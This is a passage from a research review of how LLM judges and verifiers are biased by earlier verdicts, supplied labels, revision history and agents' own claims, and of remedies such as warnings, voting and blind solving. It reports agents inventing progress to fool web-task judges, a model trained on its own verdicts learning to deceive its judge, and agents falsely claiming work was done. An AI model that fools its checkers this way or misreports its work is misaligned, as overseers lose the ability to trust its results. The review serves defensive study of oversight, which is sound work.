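Even so, the experiment doesn't show that passing on labels makes this pipeline less accurate, because every label it supplied was wrong. In normal use, about half of the labels would have been right, and some of those might have helped GPT-4.1. Without labels, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 215 of 441, slightly below the original classifier's 219, so there was little reason to trust its judgment over the classifier's.

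A second check is meant to catch errors that the first one missed, and a reviewer that follows the first label catches fewer of them. Hiding the label would solve only part of the problem, because GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong label as the classifier on 146 of the classifier's 222 errors without seeing that label. This rose to 181 when it saw the label.

### Earlier verdicts on other items

When an AI checker does many checks in one conversation, the prompt also contains earlier verdicts on other work. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave 12 models yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each of 63 test items appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

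The history changed a model's most common answer in 15.3% of comparisons, though some of these changes may be due to chance. A history of 5 questions had about the same effect as one of 50. The effect was more than twice as large on items where the model's answers already varied without a history as on items where they were always the same.

Code review was the most affected of the three tasks, with changes in 29% of comparisons. Kapetanovic and colleagues found the opposite. Because the results conflict, it would be unwise to assume that code checkers resist old verdicts. The two experiments differ in many ways, including whether the old verdict was about the same code.

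Temkit's published numbers, read by the paper's own definition, suggest that models became more lenient after seeing earlier verdicts, whether those were mostly negative, balanced or mostly positive. The paper instead concludes that models drift towards the verdicts already in the conversation, with an additional pull towards "no". It defines the shift after a mostly negative history as the share of "no" answers with the history minus the share without it. This shift averaged −0.11, which would mean that models answered "no" less often after a series of rejections. The share of "no" answers also fell by 0.10 after a balanced history, and the share of "yes" answers rose by 0.05 after a mostly positive one.

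Another of Temkit's tests supports this reading. On the code questions, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B initially gave "Yes" an average probability of 13% and 14%, and both a mostly negative and a mostly positive history raised it. A balanced history moved the two models by 30 and 45 percentage points on the same questions. These shifts are too large to be decreases from 13% and 14%, so they don't fit the alternative reading that the history made "yes" less likely.

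When Temkit replaced the earlier judgments with trivia questions, the shifts shrank to 0.05 and 0.18, so most of the effect on these two models came from having earlier judgments in the conversation. The content of those judgments seems to have mattered less.

### An earlier audit and repair

In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Parsa and Kasra Mazaheri give more careful evidence that earlier checks can make a checker lenient. They had three open-weight models check step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Before some checks, the conversation already contained an exchange in which the model had audited a different solution and then corrected it. The request to check the new solution was always identical.

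They compared this with a neutral exchange of about equal length, in which the model only restated a problem in its own words. The false-reject rate was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower after the earlier audit and repair than after the neutral exchange, for all three models and all five wordings of the request. The neutral exchange itself had little effect on two models and slightly raised the third's false-reject rate.

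Mazaheri and Mazaheri also tested faulty solutions to find out whether the models had become more lenient or better at telling good work from bad. The table shows the results for their main wording, first with no earlier exchange and then with an audit and repair. d′ and c are calculated from the published rates, and a higher c again means a more lenient checker.

| Checker | Correct solutions failed | Faulty solutions passed | d′ | c |
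|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% → 15.7% | 9.2% → 9.5% | 2.23 → 2.32 | −0.22 → −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% → 19.7% | 9.9% → 11.5% | 2.02 → 2.05 | −0.28 → −0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% → 62.6% | 3.1% → 4.3% | 1.37 → 1.40 | −1.18 → −1.02 |

All three models rejected fewer correct solutions but also accepted more faulty ones, which is what a shift in the threshold would produce. The threshold moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and the shift was statistically significant in 13, while the change in d′ was not significant in any.

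The models' ability to tell good work from bad may still have changed. Estimates of d′ rose in 13 of the 15 combinations. A change in d′ also had to be twice as large as a change in c to count as significant, because the formula for c halves the random error in the two rates and the formula for d′ does not. Mazaheri and Mazaheri therefore claim only that any improvement was too small for them to detect.

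The extra leniency probably helped these models because they had been too strict. One author read 50 of Ministral's false rejections and judged that 41 were simply wrong, 8 were defensible on a stricter reading, and 1 seemed to come from an error in the benchmark's label. In one of the 41, the model confirmed that a calculation was correct and then objected to its units.

With equal numbers of correct and faulty solutions, the models' overall accuracy rose in all 15 combinations, significantly in 6. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed 3.5 fewer of every 100 correct solutions and passed 1.6 more of every 100 faulty ones. When correct and faulty solutions are equally common, this shift does net harm if passing a faulty solution is more than about 2.2 times as harmful as failing a correct one.

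The benefit also disappeared when the two Qwen models reasoned before answering. Reasoning had already reduced their false-reject rates to about 6%. The earlier audit and repair still made them more lenient but no longer raised their accuracy.

Based on Temkit's conclusions, Mazaheri and Mazaheri expected an audit that had found an error to make a checker stricter. Instead, Ministral was more lenient after such an audit than after an ordinary one, with all five wordings. Mazaheri and Mazaheri take this as evidence against Temkit's account, but the two sets of results agree if Temkit's formula means what it appears to mean.

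The evidence from the other models is weaker. In 37 of the 50 cases where Qwen3.6-27B was supposed to repair a faulty solution, its repair still ended by calling the solution correct. The larger Qwen model showed a clear difference with only one wording. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found no single part of the earlier exchange that explained the effect in all three models, and they don't claim to know the mechanism.

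The researchers chose these three models because their false-reject rates changed when they were prompted to be strict or lenient. They excluded two Gemma models that barely responded to such instructions. One of those became 1.6 points stricter after the audit and repair, so the leniency may not extend to every checker.

### When an earlier score helps

Kapetanovic and colleagues say that earlier scores can help human raters whose individual ratings are noisy. They cite *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, by Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), which instead tested how well language models could predict 301 young smokers' ratings of messages encouraging them to quit. The best models predicted 45% to 49% of ratings exactly when they saw seven earlier ratings by the same person, and at most 39% without them. The earlier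 ratings helped because they showed what that person liked, whereas a random score contains no such information.

Direct evidence on human raters is mixed. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), people rated chatbot replies with or without seeing the number 100 as an anchor. In one version of the experiment, those who had used chatbots before gave average ratings of 80 with the anchor and 48 without it. But a randomized trial with academic reviewers, *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), found no evidence that their own earlier scores anchored them. Of the 54 reviewers who could revise a score, 15 changed their overall score, all upwards. A modest effect could easily go undetected in a group this small.

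Some developers deliberately put a score in the prompt. To make a judge use its scale more consistently, a method in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) has it score one example from the same category, then includes that example and its score when the judge rates new answers. Unlike a score from a revision loop, this score is for a different answer from the one under review, but if it is too generous, the judge may overrate the new answers too.

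## Do warnings, checklists and longer reasoning help?

The easiest way to protect a checker is to leave the claim in its prompt and tell it to be careful. Brown and colleagues, Kapetanovic and colleagues and *Gaming the Judge* all report tests of such a warning and of other remedies that leave the claim in the prompt. In the table, each arrow runs from the result without the remedy to the result with it.

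| Remedy | Study and checker | Effect of the false claim | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line warning | Brown and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 | Harmful flips 18% → 5% | Helpful flips 30% → 12% |
| Learned instructions | Same | Harmful flips 18% → 8% | Helpful flips 30% → 13% |
| Evidence checklist | Same | Harmful flips 18% → 16% | Helpful flips 30% → 19% |
| Second-pass audit | Same | Harmful flips 18% → 16% | Helpful flips 30% → 29% |
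| Warning | *Gaming the Judge*, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 | Rise in false accepts 7.5 → 3 points | More good runs failed |
| Warning | Same, GPT-4o | Rise 27 → 18 points | More good runs failed |
| Warning | Same, Pixtral-12B | Rise 36 → 32 points | More good runs failed |
| Rubric | Same, several judges | Smaller rise for some judges | More good runs failed |
| 32 votes instead of 4 | Same, GPT-4o | Relative rise 93% → 84% | Eight times as many judgments |
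| Longer reasoning | Same, Claude Sonnet 4 | Relative rise 36% → 22% | Up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000 |
| Warning | Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1, scores | Shift −0.43 → −0.46 | 6% more tokens |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Same | Shift −0.43 → −0.63 | 18% more tokens |
| Warning | Same, GPT-4.1, labels | Loss of accuracy 7.8 → 0 points | Accuracy without a label 76% → 74% |
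| Step-by-step reasoning | Same | Loss of accuracy 7.8 → 5.5 points | Accuracy without a label 76% → 68% |

### Warnings and checklists for a checker with tools

Brown and colleagues tested their four remedies against the false expert's note. The warning said that any earlier review or stated outcome might be unreliable or adversarial, and told the checker to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. The learned instructions, which they distilled from the checker's past runs, told it to list every requirement, test each one and ignore any stated outcome.

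The evidence checklist required the checker to work out the requirements itself and cite something it had observed for each one before passing the run. In the audit, a second pass without tools reviewed every failing verdict and overturned any that cited no specific observed failure.

The two remedies that mention earlier verdicts cut harmful flips by more than half, while the other two hardly reduced them. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the warning and the learned instructions knowing what kind of note the checker would face, so these are best-case results. In an appendix, they describe the learned instructions as blind to the attack, but those instructions include "expert already reviewed this" as an example of something that isn't evidence.

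The checklist and the audit may have done little because they guard against missing evidence, whereas Sonnet 4.6 usually had the right evidence and deferred to the agent's claims anyway. In one web research run, the agent cited a Wikipedia cast page in a footnote without giving the page's address. The checker accepted the footnote when there was no note from the agent, but counted it as a failure when given a note that the work was incomplete. The audit would probably let this verdict stand because it cites a specific, observed fault. The audit also can't correct a false report of success, because it doesn't cover passing verdicts.

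Checklists can even make a checker less accurate. In a pilot described in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a model looked for security flaws in 30 pairs of functions. It judged 10 pairs correctly when it worked step by step, and 11 when it also had facts from a program that analyzes code. When it got those facts as a checklist, it judged only 5 or 6 pairs correctly, because it called more functions safe after working through the list. When asked to revisit its verdicts, it judged 9 pairs correctly, and five of the seven verdicts it changed became false alarms about code that was already fixed.

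Writing down the evidence also doesn't ensure that a judge will use it. The judges in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) could rule that the evidence on a claim was mixed. When asked to list the evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra still ruled for one side 27 times, and in 18 of those cases it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same in 23 of its 33 one-sided rulings.

### What warnings cost on web tasks

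*Gaming the Judge* warned judges to base their decisions on the agent's actions and the screenshots, and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. The warning helped most with the judges that were least misled without it, removing 60% of the rise in false accepts for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, a third for GPT-4o and about a tenth for Pixtral-12B.

With the rubric, each judge first wrote a list of key points the agent had to complete, then applied it under strict rules. For example, a price filter that was slightly too broad counted as a failure. The rubric helped less consistently than the warning. With either remedy, several judges' false-accept rates still rose by at least 10 points.

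Judges that were harder to mislead also failed more successful runs. According to the study, strong warnings, or removing the agent's reasoning, reduced flips from a correct fail to a pass by up to 30–40%. They also lowered recall, the share of successful runs that a judge passes, by 10 to 20 points. A loss of 10 points would be 44 of the study's 440 successful runs. By comparison, the smaller rise in false accepts with the warning amounts to about 16 of the 360 failed runs for o4-mini and 32 for GPT-4o. This comparison slightly understates the warning's benefit, because a stricter judge would also reject some failed runs that it used to pass even without any rewriting.

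*Gaming the Judge* concludes that these remedies mostly made the judges stricter and did not help them tell real progress from invented progress. The results fit that explanation, but the judges may also have become somewhat better at telling the two apart. A stricter judge may fail good work in every batch, but the strictness helps only when an agent's account is false. Some checkers may already be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes models rejecting correct programs, often confidently citing requirements that nobody had stated.

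### More votes and longer reasoning

The experimenters also gave the judges more computation. For some judges, they took the majority of several independent verdicts, and they let Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before giving a single verdict.

The percentages reported for these tests must be relative increases. GPT-4o already passed 29% of failed runs before any rewriting, so its false-accept rate could not have risen by 93 percentage points. Using 32 votes instead of 4 would have reduced the rise caused by invented progress from about 27 percentage points to 25. Voting helped more against a merely confident style, for which GPT-4o's relative rise fell from 23% to 15%.

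Voting removes random errors, but it can't remove an error that most of the votes share. If a false claim gives a judge a 60% chance of passing a failed run, the majority of three independent votes will pass it 65% of the time, and adding more votes will make the wrong verdict even more likely. *trajectory-judge* (2026) found that taking three samples instead of one from a model with 14 billion parameters changed the share of silent faults it caught by less than one percentage point.

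Longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 up to a point. The confident style raised its false accepts by 23% in relative terms with 1,000 tokens of reasoning, but by only 12% with 4,000 to 8,000. Larger budgets were less effective. More reasoning helps only if the judge spends it on the doubtful claim. In *trajectory-judge*, a judge went through all six steps of a run and approved it, even though the agent claimed in its closing message to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record.

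### Old scores and wrong labels

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. They also tested an instruction to analyze each criterion separately before scoring. The score test reused the summarization text from the previous section, with GPT-4.1 again as the judge.

| Prompt | Score without history | Average score with a failing prior score | Change per extra point in the prior score |
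|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.25 | 3.82 | 0.27 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.01 |

Neither instruction reduced the gap between the two scores, and step-by-step reasoning widened it by almost half. The whole increase came from a higher score without a history, while the score with a prior score hardly changed. But reasoning made the judge more sensitive to the prior score's value. Assuming a linear relationship as before, a prior score of 1.0 would lead to a new score of about 3.1 with reasoning, compared with 3.4 without it.

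The warning worked better than the gap suggests. It stopped the prior score's value from affecting the new score and brought the average just above the pass mark of 4. A roughly constant penalty remained, which may come from presenting the text as a second attempt. These results come from a single text, so they are weak evidence of how often a warning would help.

The same two instructions had different effects on the 441 messaging samples. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages and combine the samples that the original classifier got wrong with those it got right.

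| Prompt | Correct without a label | Correct with a wrong label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 215 | 175 | 40 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 231 | 187 | 44 |
| Warning | 229 | 213 | 16 |

With the warning, GPT-4.1 did almost as well when it saw a wrong label as it had with the plain prompt and no label. For the samples the classifier had got right, the warning brought the average loss of accuracy to zero. Seven of 163 correct verdicts still changed to the wrong label, but other changes offset them. Because every label in the test was wrong, the results don't show how many correct labels the warning would have made GPT-4.1 reject.

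### Why the results differ

In Kapetanovic and colleagues' tests, the warning helped with labels but not with scores. The choice of model can't explain the difference, because GPT-4.1 was the judge in both tests. The measure may partly explain it, since a score can drop by 0.4 without changing a verdict, while any change to a label is a different answer. The kind of claim probably matters too. A judge that rejects a supplied label can still compare the message with the definitions of the three categories, but it has no definition for deciding whether a summary deserves a 4.0 or a 4.5.

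In web tasks, judges used the agent's reasoning to interpret clicks and screenshots. The false claims were part of that reasoning, so judges who distrusted it also lost useful information. The expert's note was a single sentence that Sonnet 4.6 could disregard, and the model had tools to gather its own evidence.

Telling checkers which kind of statement to distrust seems to help but is not enough. All three warnings did this, yet the score shift persisted after one, and another barely helped Pixtral-12B. A warning also can't give a checker an ability it lacks. The checkers in Advani's study still performed close to chance after being warned that agents sometimes claim to have done work they haven't.

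### When does a warning pay?

Brown and colleagues say that the remedies that reduced harmful flips most reduced helpful flips even more. This is true of the one-line warning in percentage points, since it cut harmful flips by 13 points and helpful flips by 18. In relative terms, it cut harmful flips more, by 72% compared with 60% for helpful flips. The effect on accuracy depends on how many verdicts each rate applies to.

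Let a be the checker's accuracy without a note, h the harmful flip rate and g the helpful flip rate. If every prompt contains a note that contradicts the checker's own verdict, its accuracy becomes:

accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)g

For a checker that is right 80% of the time without a note:

without the warning: 0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.30 ≈ 0.72

with the warning: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.12 ≈ 0.78

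The warning raises accuracy when the correct verdicts it saves outnumber the corrections it loses. If a is the checker's accuracy without a note, this happens when 0.13a is greater than 0.18(1 − a), which means a is above about 58%. If a is 80%, the learned instructions would give an accuracy of 76%, the audit 73% and the evidence checklist 71%, which is no better than using no remedy.

The calculation assumes the note always contradicts the checker's own verdict, so the note is right exactly when the checker is wrong. If the checker is right 80% of the time, the note is right only 20% of the time. A real reviewer would usually be right more often than that and would often agree with the checker.

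Suppose instead that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the checker's, that notes agreeing with the checker have no effect, and that the flip rates stay the same for notes that disagree with it. The warning then raises accuracy from 76% to 79% if the reviewer is right half the time, but lowers it from 84% to 82% if the reviewer is right 90% of the time. It helps only when the reviewer is right less than about 74% of the time.

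The benefit also depends on the baseline. In Brown and colleagues' main experiment, Sonnet 4.6's harmful flip rate was 11% rather than 18%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In that experiment, 81 helpful flips offset 78 harmful ones, so Sonnet's accuracy was about 75% with or without the note. If the warning reduced each kind of flip by the same proportion as in the remedy test, accuracy would rise by less than one percentage point. Opus 4.7 has more to gain, since the note lowered its accuracy from 76% to 62%, but Brown and colleagues tested the remedies only on Sonnet 4.6.

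### Should a checker ignore claims or weigh them?

Kapetanovic and colleagues argue for leaving irrelevant metadata out of the prompt when the workflow allows it. Their argument is strong for their random scores and for scores of drafts the agent has since revised. Even a relevant verdict can undermine a second check meant to be independent, and a checker usually can't tell how reliable the verdict's source is.

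Brown and colleagues want checkers to use earlier verdicts, but only when their own investigation confirms them. They point out that the note also corrected wrong verdicts, sometimes by prompting a better check. Under their proposal, an earlier verdict can guide the checker's investigation but adds nothing to the evidence it finds, whereas Bayes' rule would also count the verdict itself as evidence. A reliable reviewer's verdict should carry some weight of its own, especially when the checker can't settle the question itself.

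A separate question is whether a warning can teach a checker to weigh a claim. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had four judges check whether an answer cited an internet standard that a later one had replaced. The judges saw both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, from which any explicit statement of the replacement had been removed. They could also see a line from a record of replacements. With a correct record, they caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations.

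The experimenters then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. In one version, they added a true warning that the record was incomplete. They also measured false alarms on 48 standards that the record correctly listed as in force. Newer documents had updated these standards but not replaced them.

| Judge | Outdated citations caught, of 24: no record / record / record and warning | False alarms, of 48: no record / record / record and warning |
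|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 / 1 / 22 | 6 / 0 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 / 9 / 23 | 8 / 0 / 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 / 9 / 17 | 9 / 4 / 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 / 0 / 5 | 6 / 0 / 1 |

With the warning, three of the judges regained most of the catches they had lost, but most of their false alarms returned too. Shah and colleagues think this looks more like the judges ignoring the record than using it better.

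But a judge that gave the record the right weight might behave much the same way. The record listed all of the current standards and half of the replaced ones as in force, so an "in force" entry only halves the odds that a standard has been replaced. A judge that was 90% sure from the texts that a standard had been replaced should still be 82% sure after reading the entry. It should therefore flag most of the outdated standards again, and some of the false alarms would return. A judge that gave the record a little weight should raise slightly fewer false alarms than one with no record, but 48 cases are too few to detect such a small difference.

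Letting a judge report a conflict may preserve information that is lost in a forced choice. In a follow-up without the warning, Shah and colleagues added an option to report that the record and the evidence disagreed. Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, but the other judges chose it at most three times.

None of these studies gave the checker the source's error rate. The models Batra and colleagues tested gave more weight to peers with a good track record, so a stated error rate might work better than a general warning. Experimenters could vary that rate and compare the change in the checker's confidence with the change Bayes' rule requires.

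## Does it help to hide the claim or make the checker answer first?

A checker that has been warned still has to decide how much of a claim to believe. A developer can take that decision away by hiding the claim, or by making the checker write down its own answer before it can use the agent's. Hiding the claim may achieve little on its own. In Advani's study, removing closing messages barely helped the checkers, which couldn't tell from the rest of the run whether the agent had succeeded. The clearest gains come on problems the checker can solve itself.

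### Training a model against its own verdicts

Developers sometimes train a language model on its own verdicts because this requires no answer key. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested this training on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. The model had to answer in a fixed format without reasoning at length, which held its accuracy to about 21%.

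In each round of training, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and then scored them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then trained the model to prefer an answer it had passed over one it had failed on the same question. A program compared the final answers with the answer key, but the training never used the result.

On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers that the model passed rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of passed ones, the pass rate did not climb like this and accuracy rose by three points, so the inflation came from training on the verdicts. The wrong answers that the judge passed after training were shorter on average than before, with tidy working and faulty arithmetic, so length or boasting doesn't explain why they passed.

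Zhou then gave the answers to judges that were not used in the training. Each arrow in the table points from the value before training to the value after it. The rates for correct answers are calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% → 91% | 96% → 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 95% → 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 95% → 93% |
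| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 75% → 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| Panel (Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all pass) | 44% → 55% | 75% → 64% |

The answers also misled models from other families, though Gemma was already passing three-quarters of the wrong answers before training began. For Qwen3-4B, d′ fell from about 1.4 to 0.5. The judge had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which a stricter pass mark could not have fixed.

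When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both the answering model and the judge, the pass rate rose clearly in only three of five training runs.

### Why a panel didn't solve the problem

The panel in the table passed an answer only if all three members did. It passed 55% of the wrong answers in the training run shown, and 65% on average over three runs. Llama alone passed 57% in the run shown, so requiring two more votes lowered that rate by less than two points.

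A panel like this works best when its members make unrelated mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of an agent's wrong answers look plausible. Each of three judges passes 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest, and so passes half of all the wrong answers. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, all three would pass the same wrong answer only 12.5% of the time. Because they favor the same answers, the panel passes far more:

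0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.37

If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the figure rises to 0.9³, or 73%.

In Zhou's test, the panel passed 44% of the wrong answers before the training and 55% after it. If the members' mistakes had been unrelated, it would have passed 24% and 47%. The members already shared many mistakes, and the training then made each of them easier to fool. Training the model to satisfy the whole panel was no better. The panel's false-accept rate rose from 41% to 73%, and the rate for Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

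Zhou proves that the problem affects any voting rule, such as majority voting, in which an extra vote to pass can never turn a pass into a fail. The proof assumes that all the judges respond to a single measure of plausibility. Real judges fit that assumption only roughly, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 between their verdicts on wrong answers. A judge that solved each problem itself would not fit it at all. If a panel had to be unanimous to pass an answer, including such a judge could cut the panel's false-accept rate to that judge's own rate or lower.

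### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring the answer, and to reject the answer if unsure. On a sample of 128 questions, Qwen3-4B still passed 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with 89% without the instruction.

In the next version, the judge still saw the question, the proposed answer and the working, but it had to begin by writing "My answer:" followed by its own answer. It then compared the two, and the proposed answer passed only if they matched. If the proposed answer was 42 and the judge had written 36, the proposed answer failed, however convincing its working.

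The false-accept rate fell to 1.2%. That is a single mistake in a sample of about 90 wrong answers, so the true rate could be as high as 6%, which is still far below 71.9%. The judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time, even though it could see the proposed one. Llama-3.1-8B also improved, passing only 3.5% of wrong answers when it had to answer first.

In a stricter version, called blind solving, the judge never sees the proposed answer. It solves the problem from the question alone, and the proposed answer passes if it matches. On the full test set, Qwen3-4B passed 1.2% of the wrong answers produced before the training and 1.0% of those produced after it. It still passed 97% of the correct answers on these problems, about as many as when it scored them in the ordinary way.

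Zhou also used blind solving as the reward in training. Across three training runs, the judge passed none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward stopped the answering model from learning to deceive the judge but hardly changed its accuracy at mathematics.

Zhou attributes the improvement to the judge committing to an answer before it uses the proposed one. But under the new procedure the judge also no longer decided the verdict, since a mismatch now meant a fail. Under the earlier instruction, a judge could work out 36, read 42 and pass it anyway, much as the checker in the migration deferred to the expert. The models that Qu and colleagues tested also answered first, but they could then change their answers, and often did when their peers agreed on a wrong one. Answering first may therefore protect a checker only if it can't revise its answer afterwards. A test could separate the two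 effects by having the judge commit to an answer and then letting it decide the verdict.

The blind solver's advantage may also come partly from having more room to reason. In the runs with Gemma as the answering model, the ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens for its verdict, while the blind solver could use up to 2,048 and reason before answering. On the same sets of answers from two of those runs, Qwen3-4B passed more than 60% of the wrong answers when it scored them and at most 1% when it solved the problems blind.

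### A ceiling on false accepts

Zhou derives a limit on how often this kind of checker can pass wrong work. Let A be the agent's answer and S the checker's own. The checker passes A only if S = A. When A is wrong, S can equal it only if S is wrong too, and therefore:

P(pass | A wrong) = P(S = A | A wrong) ≤ P(S wrong | A wrong)

The false-accept rate can't exceed the checker's own error rate on the problems the agent got wrong. If the checker works independently of the agent's answer, a developer can measure that error rate by having the checker solve those problems blind.

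Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems blind, which gives a ceiling of 1 − 0.93 = 0.07. In 100 problems that the agent got wrong, the checker would get 93 right and reject the agent's answer every time. It could pass at most the other seven. (If the 93% covers all the test problems, its accuracy on the ones the agent got wrong would be slightly lower, and the ceiling about 0.08.)

The actual rate of 1.2% is well below the ceiling because two wrong answers often differ. Dividing 0.012 by 0.07 suggests that the checker repeated the agent's mistake in about one in six of the cases it got wrong. That share could be much higher for models that tend to make the same mistakes.

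When the judge was told to solve the problem first, its false-accept rate was 0.719. That is 0.649 above the ceiling, the highest rate possible for a judge that solves the problems independently and passes only exact matches. Zhou concludes that the proposed answers had anchored the judge, and calculates that the judge's own answers must have carried at least 1.2 bits of information about the proposed ones, slightly more than the result of one coin toss.

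Both conclusions depend on the judge having solved each problem and compared the answers as instructed. A judge that ignored the work and passed 72% of answers at random would exceed the ceiling by the same amount without being anchored, so the excess alone can't distinguish anchoring from leniency or a failure to do the calculation. The judge's behavior in the other test is more informative because it shows that the model could find the right answer while seeing the wrong one.

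The difference between the judge's pass rate and the agent's accuracy also can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. For an agent with 21% accuracy, the difference can be at most 79 points, and Zhou measured 73.5. When the model could reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and training produced a difference of only 9 points. It gave fewer wrong answers, but the judge still passed 54% of them.

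### How far does the result extend?

Zhou's checker was the same model as the agent it checked, but it could reason at length and the agent could not. It solved 93% of the problems, compared with the agent's 20%, so a developer could discard the agent and use the checker's answers. In practice, checking matters more when the two are closer in ability, and then rejecting every answer that differs from the checker's would throw out more correct answers.

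This kind of checker rejects a correct answer from the agent whenever its own answer is wrong, so its false-reject rate equals its error rate on problems the agent gets right. The next table shows the results for some invented levels of accuracy. The figures hold only if the checker is equally accurate whether or not the agent is right, and those in the last column also require that the checker and the agent never make the same mistake.

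| Agent correct | Checker correct | False accepts, at most | False rejects | Share of rejected answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 7% | 7% | 2% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 41% |
| 70% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 58% |

If the checker is weak, the upper limit on its false-accept rate is too high to be very reassuring. The actual rate may still be low, because the checker's mistakes will often differ from the agent's, but the checker will reject much of the good work.

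In Zhou's experiment with programming problems, the effect also depended on the judge's ability. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge selected one that it favored. Zhou compared how often the judge passed its selection with how often the selected program passed the tests. When the judge had to outline its own solution first, the gap between these rates shrank from 38 to 23 percentage points for Qwen3-8B but grew from 59 to 64 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

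Even for the larger judge, 23 points is a substantial error. Two correct programs can be written very differently, so the judge couldn't rely on an exact match and had to decide whether the agent's program was good enough. The mathematical ceiling doesn't apply to that kind of decision, and it doesn't directly apply to a database migration or a refund, where the result is a change in the environment. Zhou suggests that a checker could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead of an answer, but leaves this to future work.

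### Does a fresh session make the checker independent?

A simpler way to hide the agent's account is to review the work in a new conversation. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had written 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean. Each piece contained five planted errors. For example, one function for counting business days included Saturdays.

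The model reviewed each piece under four conditions. The table gives the F1 score for finding the planted errors, which false alarms reduce.

| Review | What the reviewer could see | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 28.6% |
| Same session | The whole conversation that produced the work | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the user's request | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

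The fresh review scored clearly higher than a second review in the same session. It beat a single review in the same session by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26). It found slightly fewer of the planted errors, 27% compared with 28%, but scored higher because it reported fewer things that weren't planted errors.

The first version of the paper claimed that a fresh session was better than all three alternatives. Song later audited the records and found that, in one run of the same-session review, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. The revised paper excludes this run because nobody can confirm that it contains the model's actual output. Including it would make all the differences statistically significant. The fresh session ranked first in only one of three runs, so the original claim depended on that run and the excluded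 one.

The remaining result is also hard to interpret because the fresh reviews were mostly in English and the same-session reviews were in Korean. English may have helped the model reason, but the program that matched findings to planted errors used Korean keywords, so it may have missed some errors that the model found.

A fresh session doesn't remove what a model learned in training. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) uses this fact to detect memorized answers. Claude Opus 4.6 received each of nine software problems from SWE-bench Verified in five separate sessions. On three of them, it wrote nearly the same patch each time without any analysis. For one of those three, the repeated patch differed greatly from the benchmark's own solution, and in a separate set of five runs, none of the model's patches could be applied to the code. If an agent had submitted the repeated patch, five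 fresh sessions of the same model would all have agreed with it.

In a trial from the same paper, a verifier read another session's 15 findings and the reasons for them, and confirmed them all. A director then accepted all 15. The published score implies that about ten of the findings didn't match a planted error. Song blames deference to the earlier conclusions, but the trial covered only three pieces of work and had no verifier that judged the findings without the reasons. Some of the unmatched findings may also have been real faults that nobody had planted.

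A different model might check more independently than a new session of the same model. Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that one fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64. But GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair (76 versus 82 of 145). Claude's single review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64. If the errors they missed had been unrelated, the two reviews would have found about 96 between them instead of 85, so different models still overlook many of the same errors.

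### A fresh attempt or a second look at the first answer?

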